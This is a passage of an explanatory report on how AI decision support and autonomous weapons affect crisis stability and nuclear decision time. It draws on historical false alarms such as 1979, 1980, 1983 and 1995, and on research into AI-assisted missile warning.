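# How AI in military decision systems can steady or destabilise a crisis, and the role of human reaction time

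## What crisis stability is and where AI enters a military decision

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search satellite images, flag possible targets, suggest plans to commanders and, in some weapons, select a target and fire at it. Some of these uses leave the decision to a person and others do not. A common argument is that AI that informs people should calm a crisis between armed states, because it gathers and reads data sooner and so gives leaders more time to think. By the same argument, AI that acts without people should speed the crisis towards war, because it removes the pause in which somebody might have held back.

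Both halves of the argument rest on words that governments and scholars use loosely, and "stability" is probably the worst of them.

### Stability and escalation

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis feels pressed to attack first. Two countries can have fleets at sea and troops on the border and still be in a stable crisis, provided each believes it loses nothing by waiting. The crisis becomes unstable when one of them starts to think that its aircraft will be destroyed on the runway unless it strikes first. The political scientist Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives almost the same meaning to the older phrase "strategic stability", under which war can still happen, but only if someone chooses it.

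Other writers define stability more broadly. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) counted three senses of strategic stability, the broadest being a region or a world in which states live in harmony, and complained that governments often use the phrase without a clear meaning. American officials use it most consistently, usually in the narrowest sense, which concerns incentives in the nuclear balance. In 2010, for example, they justified removing the extra warheads from land-based missiles on grounds of stability, since a missile with three warheads is a more attractive target than a missile with one.

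Much of nuclear stability depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. The standard example is a missile submarine that the enemy cannot find, because it can fire back even after an attack destroys every silo and airfield at home. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can hold its fire during a crisis, but one that expects to lose its whole arsenal in the first hour has a reason to strike first.

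Escalation is a rise in the intensity or extent of a conflict. Germany escalated deliberately in 1917 when it let its submarines sink merchant ships without warning, knowing that this might bring the United States into the war and judging the gain worth the risk. Escalation is inadvertent when neither side's leaders intend it. In the autumn of 1950, United Nations forces under American command drove north through Korea towards the Chinese border. Washington considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene, but China sent its army, though neither government had begun the year meaning to fight the other.

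Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025), in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, use "accidental" only for escalation that begins with a mistaken or unauthorised act, such as a raid on the wrong target. Better engineering may prevent accidents caused by a malfunctioning weapon. But a weapon can also cross a line that matters to the rival while working exactly as its designers intended, in which case there is no fault to repair.

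It is uncertain how often any of this leads to war. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, pointed out that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a fair caution against expecting every incident at sea to lead to a major war. But the historical record reflects decisions people made at human speed, and it concerns how wars start more than how they escalate.

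### From sensor to action

A military decision to use force follows a chain of steps: a sensor picks up a signal, and a person or machine detects an object in it, assesses what the object is, decides what to do, gives the order, and acts. The American Patriot air-defence missile battery shows where AI and automation fit, because it can run in two ways. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) uses the Patriot as its example of how these two categories blur.

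| Step | Patriot in manual mode | Patriot in "auto-fire" mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Radar sweeps the sky | Radar sweeps the sky |
| Detection | Software picks out a moving object | Software picks out a moving object |
| Assessment | Software classifies it and the operator judges the result | Software classifies it |
| Decision | The operator decides whether to fire | Rules that people set beforehand settle the matter |
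| Order | The operator gives the command | Software sends the command |
| Action | The missile launches | The missile launches |

In manual mode, the software is a decision support system, which gathers, sorts or interprets data, or recommends actions, but leaves the decision to a person. Such systems can describe a situation (by filtering reports, for example), predict what may come next (such as enemy troop movements), or recommend a course of action (such as a ranked list of targets). In auto-fire mode, the battery is an autonomous weapon, meaning that once someone has activated it, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. An autonomous weapon need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

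Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, developing targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons work only in the execution phase. Decision support can enter all four, although they judge that its use in setting goals is still more hoped for than practised. It can therefore have a smaller role than an autonomous weapon at the moment of firing but a larger one in the weeks before, by shaping which targets a commander sees.

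An autonomous weapon still depends on human decisions. People choose the types of target in advance, and usually the place and time, and the weapon applies that general choice to the particular object it encounters. The human judgement may be minutes or months old. It cannot account for anything the weapon's makers and operators did not foresee, and crises tend to produce unforeseen situations.

Reaction time is the whole interval from a warning signal to the response, including machine and human steps. Decision time is the part left for people to deliberate. In a hypothetical case, a response must begin within ten minutes of the first signal. Detection and assessment take five minutes, and passing on and carrying out the order takes two, which leaves three minutes of decision time. If software cut detection and assessment to one minute, decision time would rise to seven.

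The argument that AI gives people more time rests entirely on that sum, and it holds only under three conditions. The ten-minute limit must not shrink. The people in charge must use the four minutes they have gained instead of firing four minutes earlier. They must also spend some of their seven minutes checking whether the machine's output is correct, and the time this takes is called verification time. If a proper check takes eight minutes, the decision-maker can only trust the output or ignore it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong, makes trust more likely. Horowitz again cites the Patriot, whose crews in 2003 put false confidence in its identification of friend and foe, and friendly fire followed.

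Armed forces may also want to use the saved minutes to raise their tempo, the rate at which they complete the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. They can do this by shortening any step, including the human one. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had approved a revision of American targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which relays the report, the Pentagon expects AI to shorten the cycle from sensor to shooter and to "increase the tempo of operations". The doctrine covers conventional targeting and does not settle how a president would use extra minutes in a nuclear alarm, but it is evidence that planners see speed itself as a benefit of AI.

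### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe human control in terms of a loop. A person in the loop must approve each action. A person on the loop can only stop an action that the machine will otherwise take. A person out of the loop has no part in the action.

The word "autonomous" can cover more than one of these positions. The 2023 American definition, quoted in full in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a weapon with a person on the loop counts as autonomous. Other governments may define it differently, since international forums have no agreed definition, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the confusion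 as a practical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

American policy is changing too. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the defence secretary to update the directive on autonomy in weapons within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The April targeting doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", but it also describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, which would be a move to human on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That can be true even if the doctrine's forecast is right, because the official was describing current practice. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the department was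 setting up a command for autonomous warfare.

For crisis stability, a more basic weakness of keeping a human "in the loop" is that it sets no minimum time for the decision. An officer is in the loop whether they have three seconds or three hours to approve a strike. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes military AI as mainly decision support so far and calls fully autonomous lethal weapons a relatively remote possibility, though that judgement looks less secure after the plans of 2026. It also reports concern that people handling machine-generated targets lack the time to assess them. If so, a formal right of approval may ensure very little deliberation.

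### Seconds, minutes and days

People who argue about whether AI makes war "faster" are often talking about different clocks.

A warship's crew has only seconds to respond to an incoming missile. An earlier version of the Department of Defense directive on autonomy allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed ships and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", though not to select human beings as targets. These weapons can respond fast enough to hit the missile before it hits the ship, and they take away little deliberation because the crew had almost no time for it. The main human decision comes earlier, when the captain switches the system on. A crisis makes that decision harder because there may also be airliners nearby, or aircraft from a rival who is only probing.

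A nuclear missile attack gives minutes of warning, at most the missiles' flight time. The pressure is greatest under launch on warning, a policy or option of firing nuclear missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. Chernavskikh and Palayer write that Russia and the United States keep forces ready to launch within minutes. France has no such posture, and they write that China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which slows any launch and leaves more time to discover a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely showed an American attack, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. Software that recognises a launch sooner, or shows sooner that there has been none, could give such an officer and his superiors extra minutes. Horowitz likewise suggests that faster detection could "buy back time". Faster communications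 after the decision could also help, by letting leaders decide later and still act in time. At this scale, speed reduces deliberation only when it shortens the time people have to decide.

A political crisis runs over hours and days. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* recounts how President Kennedy, while weighing his response to the Soviet Union over Berlin in July 1961, spent a weekend reading a paper on nuclear strategy by the economist Thomas Schelling. No missiles had been launched, and governments had set the deadlines and could change them. In a crisis like this, faster analysis means that a briefing arrives on Thursday instead of Saturday. That may help a lot, or hardly at all if allies need three more days to agree. Leaders hurry in such a crisis because they choose to or because they fear what the other side will do first.

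An engagement that lasts seconds can take place during a crisis that lasts weeks, and can leave leaders with a sunk ship and a public demanding an answer by evening. Mishra, Pandey, Cole and colleagues (2025) write in the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* that designers intend lethal autonomous weapons to cut the time from sensor to shooter from minutes to seconds, and that this makes unintended escalation more likely. The time saved is in the tactical engagement. Whether it makes escalation more likely depends on what happens over the hours and weeks of the wider crisis, which the paper does not measure.

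### Who holds which view

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial intelligence* takes the view that AI mainly destabilises crises. Simmons-Edler, Badman, Longpre and colleagues (2024) say the same of autonomous weapons in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. Chernavskikh and Palayer are close to this view, since they think even decision support can unsettle a nuclear crisis. The Pentagon comes closest to publicly defending the opposite view, that AI mainly informs and steadies. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised commanders "faster access to better information" with human judgement at the centre, but he was speaking about targeting, and better targeting does not necessarily make a crisis calmer. Horowitz thinks the effect depends on how AI is used and in what setting, above all on how much confidence a nuclear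 state has in its second-strike forces. He also finds it hard to make even a weak empirical claim about what AI will do to nuclear stability, because it is so new to national security.

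## How much time people have between a warning and a response

In a nuclear alarm, decision time is whatever the other steps leave over:

*decision time = time until impact − (detection + assessment + communication + execution)*

Detection lasts from the enemy's launch until a sensor picks it up. Assessment is finding out whether the signal is a real attack. Communication includes the call to the leader and the order to the forces. Execution is the time the crews and their missiles take before the weapons are clear of their bases. The formula assumes that the leader wants to fire before the first enemy warhead lands, a deadline that doesn't apply to a leader who can wait until afterwards.

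### A missile from Russia

A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out minute by minute how the American military and president would use that time if the president chose to fire the country's land-based missiles before the Russian warheads arrived.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | Term in the formula | Minutes used |
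|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the missile's engine | Detection | 1 |
| 1 to 4 | Warning teams judge the signal and report how confident they are | Assessment | 3 |
| 4 to 10 | Staff call the president and advisers, and a general explains the threat and the options | Communication | 6 |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates | Decision | 7 |
| 17 to 20 | The president gives the order and proves his or her identity, and the Pentagon sends the order out | Communication | 3 |
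| 20 to 27 | Crews authenticate the order and the missiles leave their silos | Execution | 7 |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode | Impact | |

Impact comes at minute 27 at the earliest, which leaves 27 − (1 + 3 + 9 + 7) = 7 minutes. The schedule has no slack, because the last American missiles leave just as the first warheads land.

The president would spend part of the seven minutes listening to updates. Other senior advisers join the call if they can do so in time, but Blair notes that some have failed to in exercises and real events. Ground radars, which can confirm what the satellite detected, pick up the missiles only between minute 10 and minute 15. A president who waits for the radar data could therefore have as little as two minutes left.

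Other estimates differ partly because they count from different points. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives the president "at best 2-3 minutes" to weigh the options. The Congressional Research Service reports analysts' estimates of less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, gives potentially less than 20 minutes, but counts from detection. NTI, a nuclear security organisation, estimates that launching takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines, which leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes for all the earlier steps. None of these is an official timetable, but two to ten minutes is a plausible range for the president's own part.

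AI could mainly change the time spent on assessment and communication, since it cannot lengthen a missile's flight time. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's American warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators still interpreting incoming data.

### Shorter flights

A missile fired from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in about 15 minutes, according to Congressional Research Service figures. In Blair's timetable, the steps other than the president's decision take 20 minutes in total, five minutes longer than the missile's flight. Staff would presumably hurry, but even a president who decided instantly could be too late to save the land-based missiles.

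At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the Pacific coast indicated with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile towards the sea off Oregon. The Pentagon put William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, on a conference call. In a memo that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer considered bringing in the defence secretary but decided against it, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

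India and Pakistan are so close that even their land-based missiles leave less time than this. The physicists Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), in *Early Warning in South Asia*, worked out the flight times from first principles. For short distances on the most efficient trajectory, the unpowered part of the flight takes approximately

*T = (2R ÷ v) × √(d ÷ R)*

where *R* is the radius of the Earth (6,370 km), *v* is the speed needed to escape its gravity (11.18 km a second) and *d* is the distance. From the Pakistani air base at Sargodha to New Delhi is 581 km, which gives a little under six minutes. The powered ascent and the re-entry add about a minute each, making eight in all. Flight time grows with the square root of distance, so although this route is only about 7% as long as a typical American or Russian one, the flight takes about a quarter as long. The longest route they tabulate,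 from near Karachi to the southern tip of India, takes 13 minutes.

An attacker can choose a flatter trajectory, which reduces the missile's range but shortens a flight of about 600 km to roughly 300 seconds. In *When early warning is no warning*, Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2004) calculated that a radar India had bought from Israel might first detect such a missile about 90 seconds after launch, leaving about three and a half minutes to confirm the signal, tell the leaders, decide and act. Satellites would not add any time, since they cannot reliably detect the missile until it climbs above the clouds, which takes about a minute. According to Scientific American, American staff once took eight minutes to establish that a warning was false, which is longer than the missile's whole flight.

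Mian and colleagues concluded that leaders would have no time to deliberate and that any response would have to be predetermined and automatic. They urged India and Pakistan not to build early-warning systems. A government without such a system cannot launch its missiles in response to a false warning from it. Their calculations are more than twenty years old, but newer weapons have not given leaders more time. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* puts the flight of a supersonic missile at two to five minutes. However, a five-minute flight requires a five-minute decision only if a country can and wants to fire back before the missile lands. India cannot launch nuclear missiles on a false warning that quickly as long as it stores its warheads apart from their launchers.

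### Launch on warning

The wish to fire before impact comes from the vulnerability of missile silos, which do not move and whose locations the enemy knows. A missile still in its silo when the warheads land is probably lost. A Strategic Air Command history from 1968, published by the National Security Archive, suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to submarine-launched missiles aimed at the silos. The option entered the official war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

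Specialists often distinguish launch on warning from "launch under attack", in which a government waits for stronger confirmation, sometimes until the first explosions. But the terms are loose, and Lewis uses "launch under attack" to mean launch on warning.

The president can decline to launch promptly. The Congressional Research Service points out that submarine-based missiles might survive an attack and that bombers could leave their bases early in a crisis, so the president could delay the response. It judges that prompt launch may no longer dominate American war plans as it did in the Cold War. But a launch order cannot be reversed once sent.

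Critics want to give up the option of prompt launch, since a president without it would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence, and that no president today would be likely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* quotes Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, calling hair-trigger alert "not a thing", because the missiles fly only on a presidential order. That requirement is a good reason not to fear that a crew or a computer will fire by itself, but it does little to ease the critics' main worry, that a president will give the order because of a false alarm.

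### How quickly people react

"Human reaction time" covers activities of very different lengths. A driver who brakes when a light turns red responds in a fraction of a second, without weighing options. An officer who has to choose the right one of several rehearsed drills needs seconds, or a minute or two if the drill includes a phone call. A group that has to work out what a signal means and agree on what to do needs minutes or longer.

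Records of real alarms show roughly how long trained people take to respond. In June 1980 an American duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines about two minutes after the first false missile appeared on a screen. Group decisions took longer. Odom's *Daily Report Item* (1978) records that the Pentagon opened a conference call about a possible attack at 4.42 p.m. on 21 June 1978 and closed it seven minutes later. By then the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning command, had found a computer error. The participants had reason to doubt the alarm from the start, because it came from one of the last radars that a real missile would have reached.

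People who answer faster generally make more mistakes, because they decide on less evidence. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, connects the danger of speed to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive "System 1" thinking and slower, more deliberate "System 2" thinking. Time pressure makes leaders more likely to rely on System 1. This is plausible, but it is hard to say how large the effect would be in a nuclear alarm, because laboratory tasks have a known right answer and a volunteer who gets one wrong loses very little.

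Warning centres also differ from the laboratory, where a volunteer given ten more seconds can only think harder about the same picture. An officer who waits ten more minutes may get new evidence, such as a report from another radar or the expected time of impact passing without an explosion.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet missile attack appeared on the live warning display at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado. It also appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. It says that test software had crossed into the live display, and that NORAD's commander later admitted nobody could reproduce exactly how this had happened.

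Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the episode to President Carter in a memorandum attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officials at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong. They also received data directly from the sensors, and it did not match the picture from NORAD. The warning satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had found none. Officials on a Threat Assessment Conference, an emergency call one level below the one that brings in the president, judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

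Ten fighters still took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert. Forden adds in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that crews in the missile launch centres received a preliminary warning. This may be compatible with Brown's account, since a warning is not an order.

Six minutes was comfortable for a missile with a 30-minute flight but tight for one launched from a submarine. With only five minutes, the officials would still have had their first doubts, which came within a minute, but would have run out of time before agreeing that the attack was false. It also helped that tension between the two countries was low, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, and that some people were sceptical from the beginning. Brown took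 the outcome as proof that human judgement could override computer mistakes. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured. He argued that if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if relations had been worse, officials might have been jumpier and launched the bombers or done something more dangerous.

Seven months later a faulty computer chip caused a longer alarm. NORAD tested the circuits to the other command centres by constantly sending them a message with the number of incoming missiles, normally zero. On 3 June 1980 the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, who runs the research project Russian Nuclear Forces, uses declassified documents to reconstruct the night.

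At 2.25 in the morning, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. At 2.27 the duty controller sent the alert crews to their bombers and tankers with orders to start the engines. NORAD declared all clear at 2.28, and about a minute later the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. The missile counts then reappeared. By 2.39 the Pentagon had opened a conference call, and around that time a screen showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed.

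According to a later Senate report, all the command posts were by now convinced that the data were wrong. The Pentagon's duty officer still upgraded the call to a Threat Assessment Conference at 2.49, which triggered a series of prepared measures. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The conference ended at 2.57, 32 minutes after the first false reading. That is longer than Forden's estimate of probably less than ten minutes for each of the four famous alarms, including this one.

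As in 1979, the warning was shown to be false because satellites and radars had detected nothing. Strategic Air Command ordered engines started at minute two, and NORAD gave the all-clear at minute three. The order did no harm because starting an engine is easy to reverse. If the procedure had required an irreversible step at minute two, the correction would have come too late. The episode also suggests that time alone is not enough. The officers had plenty of time and had the right answer early, yet they kept working through their checklists. Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop does not guarantee anything.

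The fault returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Strategic Air Command again had its bombers' engines running after about two minutes. It ended its alert after 17 minutes, although the conference call had closed after four. NORAD's talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, lists a later change requiring the bombers to wait for a NORAD report of medium or high confidence, or for data directly from the sensors.

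Officials disagreed about how dangerous this had been. Brown assured Carter that human safeguards left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and rang again to say 2,200. Brzezinski knew that President Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was one minute from calling Carter to report an all-out attack when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Historians also disagree about when this happened. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing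 for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The early hour fits June better, since Forden says the November alarm started shortly before nine in the morning. Odom also wrote of the June conference, in a document that the National Security Archive has published, that he had "monitored the call last night".

### The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

The Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), produced their best-known error the year after they entered service. They watched the edge of the Earth for missiles rising against the darkness of space. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that sunlight reflected off high clouds looked like the flames of several missiles.

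Stanislav Petrov, the watch officer who reported a malfunction, was in a command centre near Moscow. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) describes how a siren sounded, a panel lit up with the word "launch", and the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. The system then reported more missiles, about five in all, but Petrov's training had led him to expect hundreds in a real attack. He also had no confirmation from radar or telescopes, and he called the alarm false without knowing whether it was.

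A shorter interval would have weakened only one of Petrov's two reasons for doubting the warning. He could count the reported missiles at once, but the lack of radar confirmation became evidence of a false alarm only later. Ground radars cannot detect a distant missile until it climbs above the horizon, so in the first minutes of a real attack they would also have shown nothing.

Podvig disputes the popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, and told Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button". The alarm went up the chain of command automatically, with several headquarters above Petrov, and Podvig says the leadership would have fired only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Forden, however, thinks that a glint resembling hundreds of launches might have led the Soviet Union to fire by mistake. Mian and colleagues say that Russia, like the United States, has a launch-on-warning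 posture, and that its leaders have three minutes to discuss and authorise a launch. They were writing two decades after the 1983 alarm, and practice may have changed. If Podvig is right about 1983, the main protection that night was a policy of waiting, and Petrov's judgement, which Podvig still admires, was an additional safeguard.

Petrov also had to decide at a time of high tension in 1983. Relations with Washington were terrible, and a few weeks earlier Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. His correct decision shows that good judgement is possible under such tension, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

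On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. The Russian radars worked properly, but to their crews the rocket's path resembled that of an American submarine-launched missile sent to explode high in the atmosphere and blind the radars, possibly as the start of a larger attack. The scientists' side had issued a notice before the launch, but the crews were evidently still not sure the rocket was harmless. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had, for the first time, activated his nuclear briefcase, which connects the Russian president with his military advisers.

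Forden writes that Russia was poised for a few moments to launch a full-scale attack. He also reasons that Yeltsin's display must have shown no massive incoming attack, because Russian satellites were then watching the American missile fields around the clock. The second claim makes the first look overstated. A leader who opens the briefcase has started a consultation and may still be far from ordering a launch. Forden estimates that the episode probably lasted less than ten minutes. With only two or three minutes, the Russians might have seen the radar track and assumed the worst, without time to see that the rocket was heading away from Russia and that no other missiles had followed.

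### Two kinds of sensor

Satellites helped clear three of these alarms and caused the fourth. The United States therefore looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, which specialists call dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars bounce radio waves off the missile. Sunlight on clouds can trigger a false alarm from the satellites, and a flock of geese can trigger one from the radars, but neither should trigger false alarms from both kinds of sensor.

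Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that each kind gives one convincing false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes. If the alarms are independent, the two will overlap about once in 26,000 years. Real warning systems are much noisier. Podvig reports that in 1979 and 1980 the command centres conferred over 1,500 to 2,000 events a year, of which fewer than 100 a year looked like a possible threat to North America. Dealing with so many events builds experience, but it may also dull people's attention. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained in 1979 of a "complacency" about false alerts that disturbed him.

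Waiting for a second sensor to confirm a warning takes time. In Blair's timetable, staff start calling the president from minute 4, based on satellite data alone, and radars may not confirm the warning until minute 15. The president could wait for the radars before giving an order, but this would use up some of the seven minutes. In South Asia, where a radar and a satellite would detect a missile at about the same moment, leaders would have to act almost as soon as the check was complete.

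Reports from separate sensors can also share an error that arises after the data leave them. In 1979 and 1980 the satellites and radars gave correct readings, but the computers that combined and passed on their reports introduced errors. A commander who looked only at NORAD's summary would have seen land-based and submarine-launched missiles together and might have taken that for confirmation. Officers discovered the mistake because they could still check the separate readings. After the 1979 alarm the Pentagon built a separate training facility so that a simulated attack could not reach the live system again, but this did not fix the faulty chip that caused the next alarm.

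## How AI data gathering and decision support can add decision time

The American timetable for a Russian missile attack gives the president seven of the 27 minutes before impact to decide. AI that only gathers data or advises could give the president more time by detecting preparations before a launch, turning raw sensor readings into a usable picture faster, or exposing a false alarm before anyone alerts the president.

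### Three ways to gain time

Most attacks need preparation. Crews drive mobile launchers out of their shelters, more submarines than usual leave port, and radio traffic changes. Software that has processed months of satellite images and intercepted signals could flag a departure from the normal pattern hours or days before a launch. This warning could add by far the most decision time, because it comes before the missile is in flight. The gain would be small against forces that are always ready, since a missile on alert in its silo or a submarine already on patrol may show little change before it fires.

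The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, drawing on government documents, contracts and commanders' statements, reports that the American military is increasingly building AI into the systems that predict a nuclear launch. Officers call this work "left of launch" because it comes before a launch on a timeline. The article criticises the practice, mainly because the same knowledge would help a government that wanted to strike first. The evidence is firmer for conventional war. Scharre and Depp (2026), who study AI and nuclear stability, say the Pentagon used AI in Iran to support intelligence analysis and planning.

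Some software for combining sensor data faster is already in use. In September 2025 a Space Force squadron in Colorado accepted new software, part of a system known as FORGE, for processing data from missile-warning satellites. Space Operations Command credited it with better speed and accuracy. The developer, SciTec, said in October 2026 that the software uses AI and machine learning to process data from satellites in all orbits in real time. SciTec was describing its own product, and did not state in its announcement how much time the software saves.

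A more ambitious version is only a proposal. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, requests software that would merge video, satellite images, radar data and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The picture should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. Responses are due by 24 September 2026. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the alerts could go to an analyst, to a person who merely supervises, or straight into automated processes. The same software could therefore inform a human decision or help remove people from it.

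Faster processing can add only a limited amount of decision time in a nuclear alarm. In the American timetable, assessment takes three minutes, so software that assessed the alarm instantly would give the president ten minutes instead of seven. It would not speed up the first detection by satellite or the later confirmation by ground radar, because the missile has to climb before either can detect it.

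The best figures are for rejecting false alarms. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that Space Force staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That works out at roughly five real events a month. The Space Force paid for software that compares dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude, to classify it as real or false. In a proof of concept with more than 100,000 tracks, the method cut the false ones by 80% without discarding a real one. The same cut in daily work would leave about 240 false tracks for each real one.

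The result is impressive, but the perfect record on real missiles is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sodders does not say how many of the tracks were real. If real missiles were as rare in the test as they are in daily work, there were only about 80 of them, and a filter that wrongly discards 1% of real missiles would have had a better than 40% chance of discarding none.

How the software handles doubtful tracks also matters. Sodders describes the aim as showing operators fewer false events. John Stengel, a manager at the software's developer, Northrop Grumman, told the defence news site C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the system would show doubtful tracks to the operator, who would decide. Hiding them would save more time, but nobody would notice if the software hid a real missile. Stengel also said that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, so some of the improvement may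 only keep the workload from growing.

The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by early 2025 but does not appear to have announced doing so. In November 2026, Agahi still described the software's benefits as depending on whether it succeeds, so it is safest to treat it as still in testing. She also describes how software could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for odd patterns in the readings that suggest a broken sensor, like the pattern produced in June 1980 by the chip that turned zeros into twos.

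The Pentagon is not treating these uses of AI as urgent. Scharre and Depp say that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

### More time for careful thought

Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that faster detection could improve leaders' decisions by giving them more time. A leader with more time is under less mental strain and can rely more on slow, deliberate "System 2" thinking, and so should be less likely to order a hasty pre-emptive strike because of a false warning.

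If the president joined the call at minute 7 instead of minute 10, the general could explain the options before the radar data arrived, and the president could then concentrate on whether the attack was real. Advisers who might otherwise miss the call would also have longer to join it. In a crisis lasting days, leaders could use the extra time to contact the other side, and Chatham House counts the chance to de-escalate among the benefits of earlier warning.

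Horowitz says that gaining decision time from AI depends on whether anyone can build effective algorithms for early warning, and he thinks that even effective algorithms would not be enough. People often trust a new technology too much during an initial period of hype. A "trust gap" follows, in which the technology has improved but people remember its early failures. During that gap, an officer might ignore software that had correctly identified a false warning, and so lose the minutes it had saved. Horowitz adds that a small trust gap might be useful in missile warning, since a slightly suspicious officer is less prone to automation bias.

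His case is plausible but theoretical. He says himself that having more time could reduce the pressure "in theory", and he has no measurements of what leaders do with an extra three minutes.

### The time it takes to check

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, call the extra decision time from AI an illusion. They agree that leaders in a nuclear alarm need more time, and that it should be "quality" time to judge whether an attack is real and whether a nuclear response would be lawful. But they doubt that AI can provide it, because people must spend time verifying the software's output.

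The argument that somebody has to probe each alarm starts with rare errors. Testing shows how often software is right on average. If it classified 99.9% of test events correctly, an officer looking at a new alarm still could not tell from that score whether the alarm belonged to the other 0.1%. In most jobs people would accept that risk, but here one false detection could lead to an unjustified nuclear strike.

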